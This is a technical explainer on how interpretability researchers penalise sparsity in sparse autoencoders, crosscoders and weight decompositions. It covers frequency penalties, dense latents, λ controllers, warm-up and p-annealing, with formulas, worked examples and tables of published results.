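One could instead weight each latent by the length of its joined decoder direction, rather than by the sum of its decoder lengths at each site. For a latent with an activation of 1 and a decoder length of 1 at each of two sites, the sum gives a penalty of 2 and the joined length gives √2, or about 1.41. Two separate latents, one for each site, would have a total penalty of 2 under either formula. The joined length therefore favors shared latents, while the sum is neutral and equals the total penalty of two separate autoencoders.

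This neutrality is a problem when the sites are two models and a researcher wants to find concepts that only one of them has. L1 training can produce latents whose decoder vector is close to zero in one model even when both models represent the concept, so a near-zero decoder vector doesn't reliably identify a concept unique to the other model.

Suppose a concept has strength 1 in model A and 0.2 in model B, and a shared latent has an activation of 1 whenever the concept is present. If u_A and u_B are the decoder lengths, the loss is

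$$(1 - u_A)^2 + (0.2 - u_B)^2 + \lambda(u_A + u_B)$$

The soft-thresholding rule applies to each length separately. With λ = 0.5, the best lengths are u_A = 0.75 and u_B = 0, so the latent looks specific to model A even though model B also represents the concept.

The second kind of false result can occur even when the concept is strong in both models. Because the sum neither favors nor discourages sharing a latent between models, training may give a common concept one latent for model A and another for model B. Each latent then appears to belong to only one model.

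Penalising the number of active latents, or fixing it with BatchTopK, removes both problems in this example. The decoder lengths then depend only on the reconstruction error, so they settle at 1 and 0.2, and splitting a shared latent into two would add an active latent. Refitting the decoder of an L1-trained crosscoder without the penalty would recover the missing 0.2, but it would not merge duplicate latents.

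The crosscoders in *Gemma Scope 2* read four layers of one model. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, they penalise the number of active latents, like the rest of the collection. McDougall and colleagues also normalise each layer's activations separately, since a layer with much larger activations would otherwise dominate the reconstruction error.

### Weights that follow a latent's activity

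Decoder norms put latents on a common scale, but a training method can also penalise some latents more than others on purpose. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, do this with an adaptive elastic net, a method from statistics that combines a weighted L1 penalty with a squared one:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda_1\sum_i w_i f_i + \lambda_2\sum_i f_i^2$$

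The weights resemble those of Candès and colleagues, who penalised each coefficient in inverse proportion to its size in the previous round. An autoencoder sees a stream of new inputs and cannot solve each one twice, so Chaudhry and colleagues keep a running average of each latent's activation. At every step, the new average is 0.9999 times the old one plus 0.0001 times the mean activation in the current batch. The weight compares this average, f̄, with a reference, which is the mean of f̄ over the most active 5% of latents:

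$$w_i = \text{clip}\left(\left(\frac{\bar{f}_{\text{ref}}}{\bar{f}_i + 10^{-5}}\right)^{0.5},\; 0.01,\; 10\right)$$

The clip function keeps the weight between 0.01 and 10. Without the upper limit, the penalty on a nearly inactive latent could become extreme.

Under this rule, a latent that is inactive early in training can stay inactive, because its average falls and its penalty weight rises, making it even less likely to activate. To reduce this risk, training begins with a weight of 1 for every latent and gradually moves to the adaptive weights. The table shows the weights for a reference value of 0.01.

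| Running average | Weight before the limits | Weight halfway through the transition | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.001 | 3.15 | 2.07 | 3.15 |
| 0.0001 | 9.53 | 5.27 | 9.53 |
| 0.00001 | 22.4 | 5.50 | 10 |

Practically all latents outside the most active 5% get a weight of at least 1, because their averages cannot exceed the reference. The average depends on both how often a latent is active and how strongly. A latent with an activation of 1 on one token in 10,000 has an average of 0.0001, while one with the same activation on every 25th token has an average of 0.04. When active, the rare latent therefore shrinks 19 times as much as the common one, which is odd for a method meant to find rare, specific concepts.

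The squared term makes the best code change smoothly with the input. Without it, if two latents have almost the same decoder direction, the L1 penalty is nearly the same whether the code uses one, the other or a mixture, so a small change in the input can switch the best code from one to the other. A one-pass encoder has difficulty learning such jumps. The squared term favours an even split between the two latents. Chaudhry and colleagues set λ₂ to 0.0001, which reduces a single latent's activation by only 0.02%, so the squared term matters mainly when the other terms are nearly equal for competing codes.

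They compared the method with TopK on Pythia 70M (4,096 latents) and Llama 3.1 8B (131,072 latents).

| Model | Target L0 | Dead latents, TopK | Dead latents, adaptive | Explained variance, TopK | Explained variance, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 0.680 | 0.632 |
| Pythia 70M | 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 0.760 | 0.719 |
| Pythia 70M | 128 | 12.0% | 3.1% | 0.904 | 0.854 |
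| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 0.505 | 0.199 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | 80.2% | 45.0% | 0.580 | 0.400 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 0.656 | 0.469 |

The adaptive method left fewer latents dead in five of the six comparisons but reconstructed worse in all six. The gap was large on Llama, where the adaptive autoencoder explained less variance with about 126 active latents than TopK did with 32. The adaptive method also did not eliminate shrinkage. At an L0 of 128 on Pythia, it scored 0.876 on a measure where higher values mean less shrinkage, while TopK scored 0.954.

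The TopK autoencoders had no auxiliary loss or resampling, which puts them at a disadvantage on dead latents. Gao and colleagues had far fewer dead latents when they used countermeasures. The comparison therefore shows that the adaptive method does better than TopK without these measures, not that it does better than TopK as researchers normally train it. Chaudhry and colleagues add that about 400 million training tokens may be too few for the most specialised latents on Llama to activate.

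Why the method works is also unclear. One passage of the paper attributes its success to weights that penalise highly active latents more strongly, but the formula penalises them less. On synthetic data with strongly overlapping directions, the adaptive weights often failed without the squared term. With both the adaptive weights and the squared term, 41% of latents were dead at an L0 of about 16, compared with 98% for TopK, and explained variance rose from 0.470 to 0.507. This suggests that the squared term is essential, even though it is small.

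### Dense latents

The adaptive elastic net gives the most active latents the smallest weights. Other researchers want the opposite for dense latents, which are active on a large share of tokens, with 10% as the usual cutoff. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that dense latents made up less than 0.06% of a JumpReLU autoencoder with about 131,000 latents, or fewer than 79 latents. But they make up a much larger share of the active code, since 78 dense latents would add at least 7.8 to the average L0.

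Anthropic counted frequently active latents in four autoencoders, using lower cutoffs.

| Autoencoder | L0 | Latents active on over 1% of tokens | Over 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |
| TopK | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| L1 | 38 | 13 | 360 |

All three autoencoders that avoid shrinkage had many more latents active on over 0.1% of tokens than the L1 autoencoder did. Only the TopK autoencoders had more latents above 1%. A separate TopK run with 100 active latents had dozens that were active on over 10% of tokens, and most of these seemed uninterpretable. Anthropic judged that frequent latents weren't a defect at low L0 and suggested training sparser autoencoders. It also reconsidered its earlier verdict on the tanh penalty, whose dense latents may have been less harmful than it had thought.

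Rajamanoharan and colleagues likewise found dense latents less interpretable than others, though this was less true in sparser autoencoders. A latent that fires on a third of all text and has no describable meaning may be a fault in training. Alternatively, the language model itself may have some directions that carry information on nearly every token, in which case a sparse code would need dense latents to reconstruct them.

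*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training creates dense latents regardless of the data. The researchers removed the subspace spanned by an autoencoder's dense latents from the activations at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, then trained a new autoencoder on what was left. If the data didn't matter, dense latents should have reappeared in other directions, but very few did. When the researchers instead removed an equally large set of non-dense latents, the new autoencoder still had many dense ones. Longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents either.

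Dense latents also tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite encoder and decoder directions. Most latents active on over 30% of tokens belonged to such a pair. This is expected if the model uses a direction for a quantity that can be positive or negative. A latent's activation cannot fall below zero, so the autoencoder needs one latent for each sign. If the quantity is rarely near zero and is positive about as often as negative, each latent will be active on almost half of all tokens. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop paper, reports that autoencoders trained from different random seeds find the same dense subspace but different latents within it.

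Sun and colleagues identified a function for some of these latents:

- Some track a token's distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text, which is information the model can use at every position.
- Some raise or lower the probability of tokens that begin with a particular letter. For one latent that was active on 16% of tokens, 98 of the 100 most affected tokens began with R.
- Some affect how uncertain the model is about the next token. Removing one pair's direction lowered the entropy of the predictions, and the effect was much smaller when the researchers froze the model's normalisation scale, through which they think it works.

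The evidence is weaker for other dense latents. Some pairs in the middle layers seem to mark whichever topic is currently active, so their meaning changes from text to text. Pushing the model along one of these latents' directions moved its output towards the topic that the latent had marked earlier in the same text. When a language model judge saw examples from that text, it could not tell which latent's topic an output matched in 2% to 5% of cases, compared with 53% to 80% when the examples came from other texts. The researchers could not rule out that these latents have a general meaning that is hard to describe.

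The removal experiment is good evidence that dense latents reflect something in the activations, but it doesn't show that each one is a useful unit of description. The instability across seeds suggests that many are not. The activations may contain a real dense subspace even if the particular latents that cover it are arbitrary.

### Penalties that rise with frequency

The L0 penalty does not discourage dense latents in particular. If p_i is the share of inputs on which latent i is active, the average L0 is the sum of all p_i. One latent active on 50% of tokens adds as much to this sum as ten latents active on 5% each. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, writing for Google DeepMind in a 2025 research update, therefore added a term that grows with the square of the frequency. The penalty can be written as

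$$\lambda\sum_i p_i\left(1 + \frac{p_i}{p_0}\right)$$

where p₀ sets the frequency at which the second term becomes as large as the first. With p₀ = 0.1, the single latent costs 0.5 × 6 = 3 (in units of λ) and the ten rarer ones cost 10 × 0.05 × 1.5 = 0.75 together.

The slope of this penalty in p_i is λ(1 + 2p_i/p₀), which acts as a separate sparsity coefficient for each latent. The coefficient is 1.02λ for a latent active on 0.1% of tokens, 3λ at 10% and 11λ at 50%. In the simplest case, a JumpReLU threshold settles at the square root of the coefficient, so a latent active on 50% of tokens has a threshold about 3.3 times as high as under plain L0.

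Training can use this penalty because p_i is the average of the latent's step function over a batch, and the straight-through estimator already supplies a gradient for that function. A penalty on p_i² alone would avoid the extra setting p₀, but Smith and colleagues point out that it penalises very rare latents too little, which pushes all latents towards the same middling frequency. Weight decompositions can penalise frequently used subcomponents in a similar way.

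In autoencoders with 131,000 latents trained on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, the new penalty largely eliminated dense latents and left how often the others fired almost unchanged. Reconstruction was slightly worse than with the plain L0 penalty at the same L0, but still compared well with that of TopK and gated autoencoders.

Whether the latents became more interpretable depends on how their scores are averaged. Smith and colleagues describe an extreme autoencoder in which a few latents reconstruct the entire input while all the others respond to specific word pairs. The average latent would be easy to interpret even though the few that reconstruct the input would not be. They therefore prefer to weight each latent's interpretability score by how often the latent activates, which is closer to what a researcher sees when looking at the active latents on a given text.

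With equal weights, the scores had no clear pattern, although the JumpReLU variants scored slightly lower. With frequency weights, autoencoders with the new penalty usually scored better than those with plain L0, although gated autoencoders were best at low L0. Most autoencoders became less interpretable as L0 rose, but above a certain L0 those with the new penalty became more interpretable. Smith and colleagues had no good explanation for this.

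They also doubted that removing dense latents is the right aim, since the new penalty may split one dense latent into several sparser ones. With p₀ = 0.1, a latent active on 40% of tokens receives a penalty of 2, while four latents that divide the same tokens equally receive a total penalty of 0.8. Both options have the same L0 and can have the same reconstruction, so training would favor the split even if the four latents are no easier to understand.

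A reader of the update objected that dense latents might be basis directions of a dense subspace, in which case splitting them would raise interpretability scores but move the latents further from the model's actual features. The reader also saw no principled reason to penalise the spread of frequencies, while ordinary sparsity losses at least relate to the length of a description of the activations. Smith and colleagues agreed that such splitting was plausible, but replied that an ad hoc training method is acceptable if the evaluation measures what matters. The reader did not trust automated interpretability scores to do so. The results of Sun and colleagues strengthen the objection because they show that at least some dense directions have a function.

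Google DeepMind nevertheless used a frequency penalty for all of *Gemma Scope 2*, as a secondary term alongside a penalty on the distance from a target L0. With an aggressive version, McDougall and colleagues removed every latent active on more than 10% of tokens. They also found that more frequent latents were slightly less interpretable. A histogram of latent frequencies can't show what happened to the information the removed latents carried. That information may now be spread over rarer latents or lost in the reconstruction error.

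### Weights based on the model's output

Frequency and average activation describe how much a latent is used, but neither measures how much it matters to the language model. In the same April 2024 update that introduced decoder-norm weighting, Anthropic proposed a penalty based on each latent's estimated effect on the model's loss. If g is the gradient of that loss with respect to the activation vector x, the effect of latent i is approximately f_i (d_i·g). The proposal adds two terms to the usual L1 loss:

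$$\alpha\sum_i f_i\,|d_i\cdot g| \;+\; \beta\,\big|(x - \hat{x})\cdot g\big|$$

The first term is meant to limit how many latents affect the model's loss on each input. It weights a latent's activation by |d_i·g|, which changes from input to input. Like the norm-weighted penalty, it stays the same if an activation halves and its decoder direction doubles in length. Suppose g = (0.5, 0.01) and two latents with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have an activation of 2. L1 penalizes them equally, but the first has an estimated effect on the loss of 1 and the second only 0.02.

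On its own, this term would reward an autoencoder for leaving influential directions out of its reconstruction. The second term counters this by penalising any estimated effect of the reconstruction error. It can miss large errors, because effects of opposite sign cancel. With the same g, an error of (0.02, −1) has an estimated effect of 0.01 − 0.01 = 0. The ordinary squared error is still needed to penalise such errors. The estimates are also linear, so they can be wrong when removing a latent would change the activations a lot.

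Anthropic briefly tried the loss on a one-layer transformer. The latents seemed about as good as those from its normal training, but Anthropic did not consider the test conclusive. There is still no evidence that the method works better than normal training.

McDougall and colleagues take the model's output into account in the reconstruction term instead. They fine-tune some finished autoencoders with the loss

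$$\frac{\text{MSE} + \alpha\beta\,\text{KL}}{1 + \beta}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{KL} + 10^{-8}}$$

where KL is the divergence between the language model's predictions with and without the reconstruction. Training treats α as a constant. It puts the two errors on the same scale, so β alone sets their relative weight. This favours latents that the model's predictions depend on, without giving any latent its own sparsity coefficient.

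## Setting the penalty's strength and changing it during training

All of these penalties require researchers to choose the sparsity coefficient λ. They usually want a particular L0, for instance to compare two methods at equal sparsity, and have to find the λ that produces it. They may also change λ or the shape of the penalty during training, because a penalty that suits a trained autoencoder can damage an untrained one.

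### Why λ does not fix L0

In the simplest case of an L0 penalty, a latent is active when its best activation exceeds √λ. L0 is the number of latents above this cutoff, so it depends on the distribution of best activations. The table gives the average L0 for three invented datasets, each with 100 latents that might be active on an input. In the first two, the best activations follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 or 2. In the third, 10 latents have best activations between 0.8 and 1.2, and the other 90 have best activations below 0.2 that come only from interference.

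| λ | L0, exponential with mean 1 | L0, exponential with mean 2 | L0, 10 strong latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80 | 89 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 61 | 78 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 46 | 68 | 10 |
| 2 | 24 | 49 | 0 |

If the activations double, λ must be four times as large to keep L0 the same, or twice as large under L1, where the cutoff is λ/2. In the third dataset, L0 stays at 10 for λ between 0.04 and 0.64, then drops to 0 between 0.64 and 1.44.

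*Sparse but Wrong* found a similar plateau in trained autoencoders. Its toy model had 50 perpendicular features, of which 11 were active on average. JumpReLU autoencoders trained on it with Anthropic's January 2025 method stayed near an L0 of 11 over a wide range of λ.

Anthropic scales activation vectors with n entries to an average length of √n so that λ is comparable across transformers of different sizes, but the same λ can still give a different L0. If the decoder directions are perpendicular, each active latent accounts for at least λ of the vector's squared length, which averages about n, so the average L0 cannot exceed about n/λ. With Anthropic's default final value of λ = 20, that limit is 38 for n = 768 and 205 for n = 4,096.

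Published values of λ are also hard to reuse because papers define the loss differently. For example, *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* uses the distance between x and its reconstruction in its standard loss, while most other papers use the squared distance.

### Sweeping λ

The simplest way to reach a target L0 is to train one autoencoder at each of several values of λ and keep the one whose L0 is closest. *Aligned Training* uses four values for its ReLU autoencoders. A sweep requires a full training run per value, but it produces the sparsity–reconstruction curve, which researchers often want anyway.

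The resulting L0 values may match only loosely. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (Yin, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) groups publicly released autoencoders for Pythia-160m by approximate L0. In the group at about 160, the TopK autoencoders have an L0 of 160 at all three dictionary sizes. The JumpReLU autoencoders range from 125 to 155 and the L1 autoencoders from 122 to 192. A difference in reconstruction within this group may therefore reflect a difference in sparsity.

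### A feedback controller

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) adjust λ automatically during training so that they can compare architectures at exactly the same L0. They describe the relationship between λ and L0 as nonlinear and dependent on the model. Their benchmark, *SynthSAEBench*, trains autoencoders on synthetic activations with known features.

The controller multiplies a starting coefficient λ by a factor m, which it updates after every batch. Since L0 varies from batch to batch, it first computes a running average of L0 and a running average of its rate of change:

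$$\bar{\ell}_t = 0.99\,\bar{\ell}_{t-1} + 0.01\,\ell_t$$

$$r_t = 0.95\,r_{t-1} + 0.05\,(\bar{\ell}_t - \bar{\ell}_{t-1})$$

Here ℓ_t is the L0 of the current batch. With a target of ℓ*, the size of the adjustment is

$$\Delta_t = 3\times10^{-4}\; g_t\,\tanh\!\left(10\,\frac{|\bar{\ell}_t - \ell^*|}{\ell^*}\right)$$

and the new factor is

$$m_{t+1} = \begin{cases} m_t(1+\Delta_t) & \text{if } \bar{\ell}_t > \ell^* \\ m_t(1-\Delta_t) & \text{if } \bar{\ell}_t < \ell^* \end{cases}$$

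The factor m stays between 0.01 and 100. The gain g_t is 0.01 when L0 is moving towards the target and 1 otherwise.

Suppose the target L0 is 25 and the running average is 30 and rising. The relative error is 0.2, tanh(2) is 0.96, and λ grows by 0.029% per batch. At about this rate, λ doubles in roughly 2,300 of the run's roughly 195,000 batches. Once L0 starts to fall towards 25, λ grows 100 times more slowly, so doubling it would take longer than the entire run. λ therefore stays almost constant while the autoencoder responds to the earlier increases. Without this reduction, λ would keep rising as L0 fell and could push L0 well below the target.

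Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used the controller for both L1 and JumpReLU autoencoders, with L0 targets between 15 and 45. A researcher who needs only one L0 can use it to avoid running a sweep, but cannot use it to tell whether the chosen target is a good one.

### A penalty on the distance from a target

The target can also go into the loss itself. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried this for JumpReLU autoencoders, and Yin and colleagues use a version of it to fine-tune finished autoencoders. They replace the activation function with a trainable ratio of two polynomials, set negative outputs to zero, and continue training at the original autoencoder's L0. Their penalty is

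$$\lambda\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}[\hat{\ell}]}{\rho\,T} - 1\right)^2, \qquad \lambda = 1$$

where T is the original L0, ℓ̂ is a smooth approximation to the number of active latents, and ρ is a correction factor close to 1. The penalty applies to the average count, so unlike the version of Rajamanoharan and colleagues, it does not discourage variation between inputs.

If ρ = 1 and L is the average count, the slope of the penalty in L is 2λ(L/T − 1)/T. The penalty therefore acts like an L0 penalty whose coefficient grows as L rises above the target T. If T is 160 and one more active latent would lower the squared error by 0.0001, training settles where the slope equals 0.0001, at an L of about 161.3. No one has to choose the effective coefficient in advance, but L0 ends slightly off target.

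Errors in the smooth count of active latents can also make the code too sparse. Yin and colleagues first estimated the count by summing a sigmoid of each latent's unclipped output. In autoencoders that started as JumpReLU or TopK models, many inactive latents had unclipped outputs just below zero, and each added a fraction to the sum. The smooth count was 190 to 209 when only 160 latents were active, so the penalty made the code too sparse early in training. For these models, they switched to counting how many pre-activations exceed the point where the output becomes positive.

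The second count failed differently. In one run, the polynomial ratio also became positive for strongly negative pre-activations, and almost every latent was active even though the smooth count still matched the target. Yin and colleagues added another penalty to prevent this.

If the measured L0 differs from the target T by more than 1%, they multiply ρ by T divided by the measured L0 and repeat the fine-tuning, up to three times. For example, if the measured L0 is 164 and the target is 160, they change ρ from 1 to 0.976. Most of the final autoencoders were within 1% of their targets, and the others were up to 5% sparser. Each round takes about 20 minutes on one consumer graphics card for Pythia-160m or Gemma 2 2B, while repeating a full training run would take far longer.

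### Warm-up

Warm-up means starting with a small λ, often zero, and raising it during training. If λ starts at its full value, the penalty can switch latents off before they have learned a useful direction.

Suppose an L0 penalty has λ = 0.25 and a feature has strength 1. Early in training, the dot product between the feature's direction and that of the closest latent is only 0.3. Activating this latent lowers the squared error by at most 0.3² = 0.09, which is less than the penalty, so training switches it off. If this happens on all inputs, the latent may stay dead. With the right direction, it would have lowered the error by 1, four times the penalty.

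If λ rises linearly from 0 to 0.25, it reaches 0.09 after 36% of the warm-up. Until then, the latent stays active and can turn towards the feature. By the end of the warm-up, the dot product has to exceed 0.5 for the latent to stay active.

The schedules in use differ widely:

| Source | Penalty | λ during training |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | tanh, with JumpReLU | Rises linearly from 0 over the whole run, to 20 by default |
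| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | L1 | Rises linearly over the first third, then follows the controller |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | L0, with JumpReLU | Starts at 1 and follows the controller from the first batch |
| Yin and colleagues | Distance from a target L0 | Constant at 1, starting from a trained autoencoder |

Under Anthropic's schedule, the autoencoder never trains at a constant λ. Over the last 20% of the run, λ rises from 16 to 20 while the learning rate falls linearly to zero. The autoencoder therefore takes smaller and smaller steps as the penalty approaches full strength, and it probably ends with a slightly higher L0 than it would have after longer training at λ = 20.

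There is some evidence that warm-up prevents dead latents, though it is not the only way to do so. On their synthetic data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had no problem with dead latents in L1 autoencoders as long as they raised λ linearly. They also saw few dead latents in JumpReLU autoencoders without warm-up, after adjusting the initial thresholds, the width of the gradient window and the initial length of the decoder directions.

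### p-annealing

Training can also change the shape of the penalty. With p-annealing, it begins with L1 and gradually lowers the exponent p of an Lp penalty. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* introduced the method for sparse autoencoders, based on a technique from compressed sensing called p-continuation. At training step s, the penalty is

$$\lambda_s\sum_i f_i^{\,p_s}$$

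The exponent p is 1 for the first 10,000 steps and then falls linearly to 0.2 at the end of training. The autoencoders trained on 300 million tokens in batches of 8,192, or about 36,600 steps, so the penalty was pure L1 for the first 27% of the run. Some weight decompositions instead lower p from 2.0 to 0.4.

Training starts with p at 1 because an Lp penalty with a low p has many local minima. In initial experiments, training with a low p from the beginning tended to get stuck. L1 training is easier and is meant to bring the autoencoder close to a good solution before the penalty becomes more concave.

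Lowering p also changes the size of the penalty. An activation of 0.01 adds 0.01 to the sum at p = 1 but 0.40 at p = 0.2. A constant λ that suits the end of training was therefore far too weak at the start, and the results were worse than with a constant p. The method corrects for this at every step:

$$\lambda_{s+1} = \lambda_s\,\frac{\sum_{j=s-q+1}^{s}\sum_i f_i(x_j)^{\,p_s}}{\sum_{j=s-q+1}^{s}\sum_i f_i(x_j)^{\,p_{s+1}}}$$

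The sums run over the latent activations in the q most recent batches. The numerator uses the old exponent and the denominator the new one, so the penalty on these batches is the same before and after the change in p.

This keeps the total penalty steady but shifts the pressure from strong activations to weak ones. Suppose an input has three active latents whose activations stay fixed at 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01. The table shows the slope of the penalty at each activation, starting from λ = 1.

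| p | λ | Total penalty | Slope at 0.5 | Slope at 0.1 | Slope at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 2.37 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 2.56 |

By the end, the strongest activation has only 11% of its original shrinkage, while the pressure on the weakest has more than doubled. The rule does not hold L0 constant, because weak latents can disappear as p falls. Researchers still have to sweep the initial λ to reach a target L0. The experiments used initial values from 0.02 to 2.0.

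### Results on chess and Othello models

The researchers tested p-annealing on two small language models, one trained on chess games and the other on Othello games. The models received only lists of moves, but earlier work had shown that their activations also represent the board. The researchers therefore had known concepts to look for in the autoencoders, such as "there is a knight on f3". They trained more than 500 autoencoders for each game, each with 4,096 or 8,192 latents.

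They used two measures based on such properties. Coverage takes the latent that best detects each property, scores it by F1 (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) and averages the scores over all properties. Board reconstruction predicts the pieces on the board from those latents that were at least 95% precise for some property on separate training games. The best autoencoders of any kind reached these scores for the positions of pieces:

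| Game | Coverage | Board reconstruction | Board reconstruction, supervised linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Autoencoders trained with p-annealing consistently did better than those with a constant L1 penalty, both in coverage and on the usual measures of sparsity and reconstruction. They matched gated autoencoders in coverage and reduced shrinkage about as much, without the gated design's extra computation. On chess, however, gated autoencoders recovered more of the model's loss. The two methods can also be combined by applying the Lp penalty to the gate values, but the best λ then differs from that of an ordinary gated autoencoder.

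These results show that p-annealing is better than L1, but not how much of the gain comes from changing p gradually. Measuring that would require a comparison with a constant low p, and the paper mentions only initial experiments with that setting.

### Dead latents under p-annealing

In the Pythia-160M test in *Aligned Training*, about 27% or more of the latents were dead under p-annealing alone, compared with about 20% for standard L1 autoencoders of the same size. P-annealing therefore did not solve the problem of dead latents and may have made it slightly worse.

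*Aligned Training* removes almost all dead latents by requiring the dot product of each latent's encoder weights e and decoder direction d to equal 1. If a single latent is to reconstruct an input exactly, this product has to be 1. In training, the method learns a free vector a and computes the encoder weights from it:

$$e = a + \frac{1 - a\cdot d}{\|d\|_2^2}\,d$$

For d = (1, 0) and a = (0.2, 0.5), the product a·d is 0.2, so the formula adds 0.8d and gives e = (1, 0.5). The latent can still respond to other directions, but its encoder can no longer be perpendicular to the direction it adds to the reconstruction.

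In a comparison with three random seeds, the combination explained more variance than p-annealing alone at most sparsity levels, but p-annealing alone recovered slightly more of the model's loss at the highest sparsity levels. The comparison covered only one layer of a small model.

### Lowering L0 works better than raising it

Any schedule for λ or p also changes L0 during training. *Sparse but Wrong* tested whether the direction of this change matters by training BatchTopK autoencoders on the toy model with a true L0 of 11. The budget started at either 20 or 2, moved linearly to 11 over the first 25,000 steps, and stayed there for the last 5,000. The autoencoder whose budget started at 20 learned the correct features, while the one whose budget started at 2 still had many incorrect latents at the end.

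When too few latents can be active on each input, mixing features that often occur together lowers the reconstruction error. Suppose feature A is present on every input and feature B on half of them, both with strength 1 and in perpendicular directions. If an autoencoder can use only one latent and it points exactly along A, the average squared error is 0.5. If the latent points partly towards B, along (0.85, 0.53), the error can fall to 0.19. Gradient descent therefore moves the latent away from A's direction.

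Separate latents for A and B would be better once the budget allows two, but training has to start from the mixed latent. *Sparse but Wrong* suggests that mixed latents are a local minimum that is hard to leave. Too large a budget does not create equally strong pressure to mix latents. With a budget of 20, the correct latents can reconstruct the input with 11 active, so mixing them does not lower the error. The autoencoder may still learn some mixed latents, but these are easier to correct as the budget shrinks.

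This gives another reason to begin with a weak penalty. With λ near zero, L0 starts high and falls as λ grows. Anthropic's initialisation, with about 10,000 latents active on each input, has the same effect. A full-strength penalty could push L0 below its final value early in training, so that it later has to rise. A controller that overshoots its target could do the same. However, the experiment changed a BatchTopK budget, not λ, and its features were perpendicular. No comparable result on a language model's activations supports the explanation yet.

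### Annealing the selection itself

TopK has no penalty to anneal, but training can begin with a softer selection of latents. Antczak, Wojciechowicz and colleagues (2026), in *LaPrune*, multiply each latent's pre-activation by a number p_i between 0 and 1. For n latents and a budget of k, these numbers always add up to k. A separate setting, γ, controls how close they are to a choice between 0 and 1:

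$$\gamma = \frac{\sum_i p_i^2 - k^2/n}{k - k^2/n}$$

With four latents and k = 2, the values (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) give γ = 0, (0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.1) give γ = 0.5, and (1, 1, 0, 0), which is ordinary TopK, give γ = 1. The values sum to 2 in each case. Intermediate values of γ give all latents a gradient, including those that TopK would leave out.

Antczak and colleagues trained autoencoders with 4,096 latents on activations from an image classifier. They compared raising γ from 0 to 0.9 over the first 23 of 30 epochs (passes through the data) with keeping it at 0.9 throughout. After training, they switched every autoencoder to ordinary TopK with 32 active latents. The last column gives the accuracy of a linear classifier that predicts the image's class from the latents.

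| Selection during training | Unexplained variance | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| γ rising from 0 to 0.9 | 0.359 | 56.6% |
| γ constant at 0.9 | 0.346 | 57.2% |
| Ordinary TopK | 1.155 | 46.9% |

The constant setting did slightly better than annealing, and the differences in reconstruction were much larger than the variation between the eight seeds. The annealed autoencoder may have done worse because it spent much of its training on a code unlike the final one. At γ = 0, every latent is active at 32/4,096, or 0.8%, of its pre-activation. Annealing did help in a separate task, finding 10 informative inputs among 200, where it raised the F1 score from 0.80 to 0.855.

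The large gap to TopK is weak evidence about normal practice, because an unexplained variance above 1 is worse than always predicting the mean, and the TopK autoencoder had no auxiliary loss to reduce dead latents.

### Tested choices and common practice

Controlled experiments have compared p-annealing with constant L1, lowering L0 with raising it, and annealed with constant γ. Yin and colleagues ran another that separates the effect of their target penalty from that of their new activation function. They fine-tuned an L1 autoencoder with an L0 of 122 in two ways, using the same data, schedule and penalty. The squared error fell from 0.0260 to only 0.0254 with a fixed ReLU, but to 0.0169 with the trainable function. The target penalty alone controlled L0 accurately but did little to improve reconstruction. When they combined the trainable function with L1 instead of the target penalty, the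 autoencoders were no better than the originals at any coefficient they tried.

Most of the other settings are common practice but lack a published comparison. Anthropic raises λ over the whole run, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raise it over the first third, but neither reports how the length of the warm-up affects the result. P-annealing uses a starting step of 10,000 and a final exponent of 0.2, with no reported search over either. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had to retune several JumpReLU settings for their synthetic data, which suggests that such values do not transfer reliably to other data.

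## Penalising the number of weight components a network needs

Weight decomposition, also called parameter decomposition, penalises the number of weight components that a network needs on an input. Researchers can compute an autoencoder's L0 directly from its latents, but it is harder to tell whether a network needs a particular weight component. Most of the changes to the method between early 2025 and April 2026 therefore concern how to test this.

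### Weight matrices as sums of rank-one parts

A rank-one matrix is the product of a column vector U and a row vector Vᵀ. When it multiplies an input x, it measures how far x points along V and adds that amount of U to the output. Parameter decomposition approximates a weight matrix W by a sum of such matrices, called subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} U_c V_c^{\top}$$

In the colour example, the matrix that turns amounts of red, green and blue into a point in the plane is

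$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1/2 & -1/2 \\ 0 & \sqrt{3}/2 & -\sqrt{3}/2 \end{pmatrix}$$

One way to split W is to make each column a subcomponent, which gives one per colour. Pure red then needs only the red subcomponent, because the other two are multiplied by zero. W has rank 2, so it can also be split into two subcomponents, one per row. Pure red would then need one of them, but pure green and pure blue would each need both. Averaged over the three pure colours, the network needs 1 subcomponent with the first split and 5/3 with the second. A penalty on the number of needed subcomponents therefore favours the split by colour, even though it has more subcomponents in total.

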